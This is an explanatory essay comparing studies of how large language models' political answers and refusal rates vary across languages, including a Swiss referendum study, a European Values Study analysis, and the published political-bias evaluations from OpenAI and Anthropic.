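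Gurgurov and colleagues used 11 wordings of the instructions but only one translation of each statement. A badly translated Turkish statement would therefore have appeared in all 11 versions and counted as a difference between languages every time. Their results make it likely that models differ more across a wider range of languages, but some of the 53 pairs may reflect the translators' choices.

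### Forty-eight referendums in four languages

Official Swiss texts reduce the translation problem. Before each national referendum, the government publishes a booklet in German, French, Italian and Romansh about the proposals. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* used the booklets' summaries of 48 proposals from 2021 to 2026 and asked models to vote yes or no.

GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 47 of the 48 votes (97.9%). Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 93.8%, Llama 4 Maverick on 58.3% and Mistral Large on 50.0%.

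These percentages are hard to compare directly, because a model that nearly always says no will be consistent almost automatically. Grok said no to between 83% and 94% of the proposals, depending on the language. If its answers in the four languages had been completely unrelated, it would still have said no in all of them about

$$0.94 \times 0.83 \times 0.90 \times 0.87 \approx 61\%$$

of the time. Its actual consistency was 83.3%. GPT-5.4 said yes to about half of the proposals, so unrelated answers would have matched on only about 13% of them. Its 97.9% is therefore much more impressive than Grok's 83.3%.

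But GPT-5.4 may have remembered the referendum results. Its votes in German matched the actual outcome of 97.9% of the referendums, most of which were probably in the news before its training ended. A model that recalls that a proposal passed might well say yes in every language. The study argues that memory can't explain its findings on language, since memory would make answers consistent. This is a good defence of the finding that Mistral Large and Llama were inconsistent, but GPT-5.4's consistency could still come from memory.

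The study did not measure run-to-run variation. It asked each question once, with the temperature set to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely answer. A model that assigns 51% probability to one answer and 49% to another will then give the same answer to the same text every time, but a tiny change in the text can reverse it. Debevc and colleagues found that this setting can make models look more stable than they are, because the uncertainty shows up as sensitivity to wording.

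Sensitivity to wording probably doesn't explain all of the changes in Mistral Large's and Llama's answers. When the researcher gave models more or less of the booklet, each model's answers stayed the same on 81% to 96% of the votes. Across languages, Mistral Large's answers stayed the same on only 50.0% of the votes and Llama's on 58.3%. The changes also tended to go in one direction, while random changes would have gone both ways about equally. Llama answered yes to 65% of the proposals in German and 94% in Italian. Mistral Large went from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh, but the Romansh figure is less reliable because the model refused to answer 42% of the questions in that language, and the study left refusals out.

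### Some questions depend on language and others don't

A model's apparent consistency also depends on the questions. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) ask whether a model behaves like one person who speaks many languages or like a crowd of people who each speak one. They used 24 questions from the European Values Study, a large opinion survey with human translations in all eight languages tested, including Czech, Norwegian and Russian. They put the answer options in all 120 possible orders and varied two details of the format, which made 5,760 versions of each question. Of more than 30 models, only seven were consistent enough to study further.

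Each version produced one answer, which the researchers grouped as agree, neutral or disagree. They then calculated how much it helps to know the language when guessing a model's answer. If $H(R)$ is the uncertainty about the answer $R$, and $H(R \mid L)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the language $L$ is known, the gain is

$$I(R;L) = H(R) - H(R \mid L).$$

The gain is zero if language makes no difference. With three possible answers, it can't exceed about 1.58 bits.

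The same model can answer consistently across languages on some questions but not on others. The average gain was only 0.12 bits on whether employers should prefer men to women, and all seven models mostly disagreed in all eight languages. It was 0.56 bits on whether people need a job to develop their talents. The models' answers also varied by language on duties within the family and the place of work in life. When asked whether work should come before spare time, Llama-3.1-70B mostly agreed in two languages, was mostly neutral in three and mostly disagreed in three.

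Labat and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training may explain this. Developers teach models to reject discrimination, which might produce the same firm answer in every language, but nobody has taught the models what to say about leisure. The explanation fits the questions about gender and same-sex parents well. It is harder to test for the other questions, because developers rarely publish enough about this training to show which subjects it covered.

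Two studies seem to disagree about the environment. Labat and colleagues found almost complete agreement that taxes should go towards preventing pollution, whereas Weeber and colleagues found their clearest differences on this topic. Both results can be right, since a model may support environmental protection in every language and still support it more often in German than in English.

A consistency percentage therefore depends on the list of questions as well as the model. Almost any large model could look consistent if a tester asked only about equal treatment, and erratic if the tester asked only about work and family. Readers need to know how the tester chose the questions, just as they need the denominator to judge a selection of a leader's quotations.

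The method also limits what we can conclude about chatbots from these results. Labat and colleagues checked which answer label the model assigned the highest probability to, and did not have it write a reply. Someone who asks a chatbot about family duties will usually get several paragraphs, which may mention both sides in every language.

### Users who cannot object to what they cannot see

Levy Yeyati and colleagues argue that these differences matter for accountability. They draw on the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote in 1970 that customers can discipline a company by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. Both require customers to notice that something is wrong. A Spanish speaker who sees only Spanish answers doesn't see that English speakers are getting better ones, and so can't leave or complain about the difference.

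The company's incentives could make this worse. Reviewing a model's political answers costs money in every language, but regulators, researchers and journalists look mostly at English. Even a study of ChatGPT's bias that drew conclusions about Brazil asked its questions in English. A company that compares costs with benefits will therefore put more effort into English, and it has little reason to fix the model's answers in Portuguese if nobody tests them.

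This argument is plausible, but the audit doesn't show that it is right. We can't tell from the shifts which language a company has neglected, because a gap between English and French may come from careful work in either one. Mistral is based in France and might be expected to take the most care with French, yet Mistral Large's social score moved by two points between English and French. Qwen-2.5 comes from a Chinese company for which speakers of all three languages are secondary markets, and it had no robust shifts with the official questionnaires. Differences in training data or in what users want could produce the same pattern.

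Weeber and colleagues' training experiment gives some reason for optimism. If training in English changes the answers in other languages equally, a company that corrected a bias in English would correct it in those languages too. But the experiment covered two small models and five closely related languages. An equal change in every language also wouldn't remove differences that already existed between them.

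The language barrier is also lower for a language model than for a politician's speech, because anyone can have a question translated and ask the model again. The bigger obstacle is that one comparison proves very little. A user who gets different answers in Polish and English cannot tell whether the language, the translation or chance caused the difference. Finding out takes asking the same question repeatedly and using several translations, which is why Levy Yeyati and colleagues see comparable measurements as the way to hold the companies that make the models to account.

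Refusals are easier for a user to notice, but it is still hard to tell that other people are getting answers. In the Swiss study, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the short questions in German and 54% in Romansh. Mistral Large, by contrast, answered in German but often refused in Romansh. Romansh has about 60,000 regular speakers, so few companies will have much commercial reason to check how their models respond in it.

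### What developers' own tests cover

Two leading developers published detailed tests of political bias in late 2025, both focused on the United States. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions that cover 100 topics from five political angles, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Many of the topics came from the platforms of the main American parties. OpenAI says it started with US English because bias can vary between languages and cultures.

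OpenAI adds that, according to early results, the main types of bias are consistent across regions, which suggests the test will work globally. But these types include giving personal opinions and covering only one side, and a model could do both in every language while favouring the left in one and the right in another. OpenAI published no scores for individual languages. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed political bias, but didn't break this figure down by language. The rate could be much higher in a language that few people use without much effect on the overall figure.

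Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for help from opposite political positions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two answers are equally thorough and helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judging its own answers, scored 94%. Checks with two other models as judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5, gave broadly similar results. Anthropic says it looked mainly at current American politics and did not assess other countries. It doesn't name the language of the requests, but its examples are in English. It also warns that results may vary somewhat between runs.

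Neither test, as published, can show whether a model treats Spanish or Arabic speakers as fairly as English speakers. Both companies may have extended their tests since.

Anthropic's method would be fairly easy to adapt. Both requests in each pair are in the same language, so a tester could measure even-handedness within French and within English, then compare the two scores. The tester would need more than one translation, because a loaded translation of one request could still skew the result. Anthropic has published the requests and the judging instructions, so outsiders could run this test. They would have to replace many of the topics, since a choice between Democratic and Republican health policy is a poor test of fairness to a voter in Mexico or France. For some languages, they could start from texts that careful human translators have already matched, such as the Swiss booklets and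 the European Values Study.
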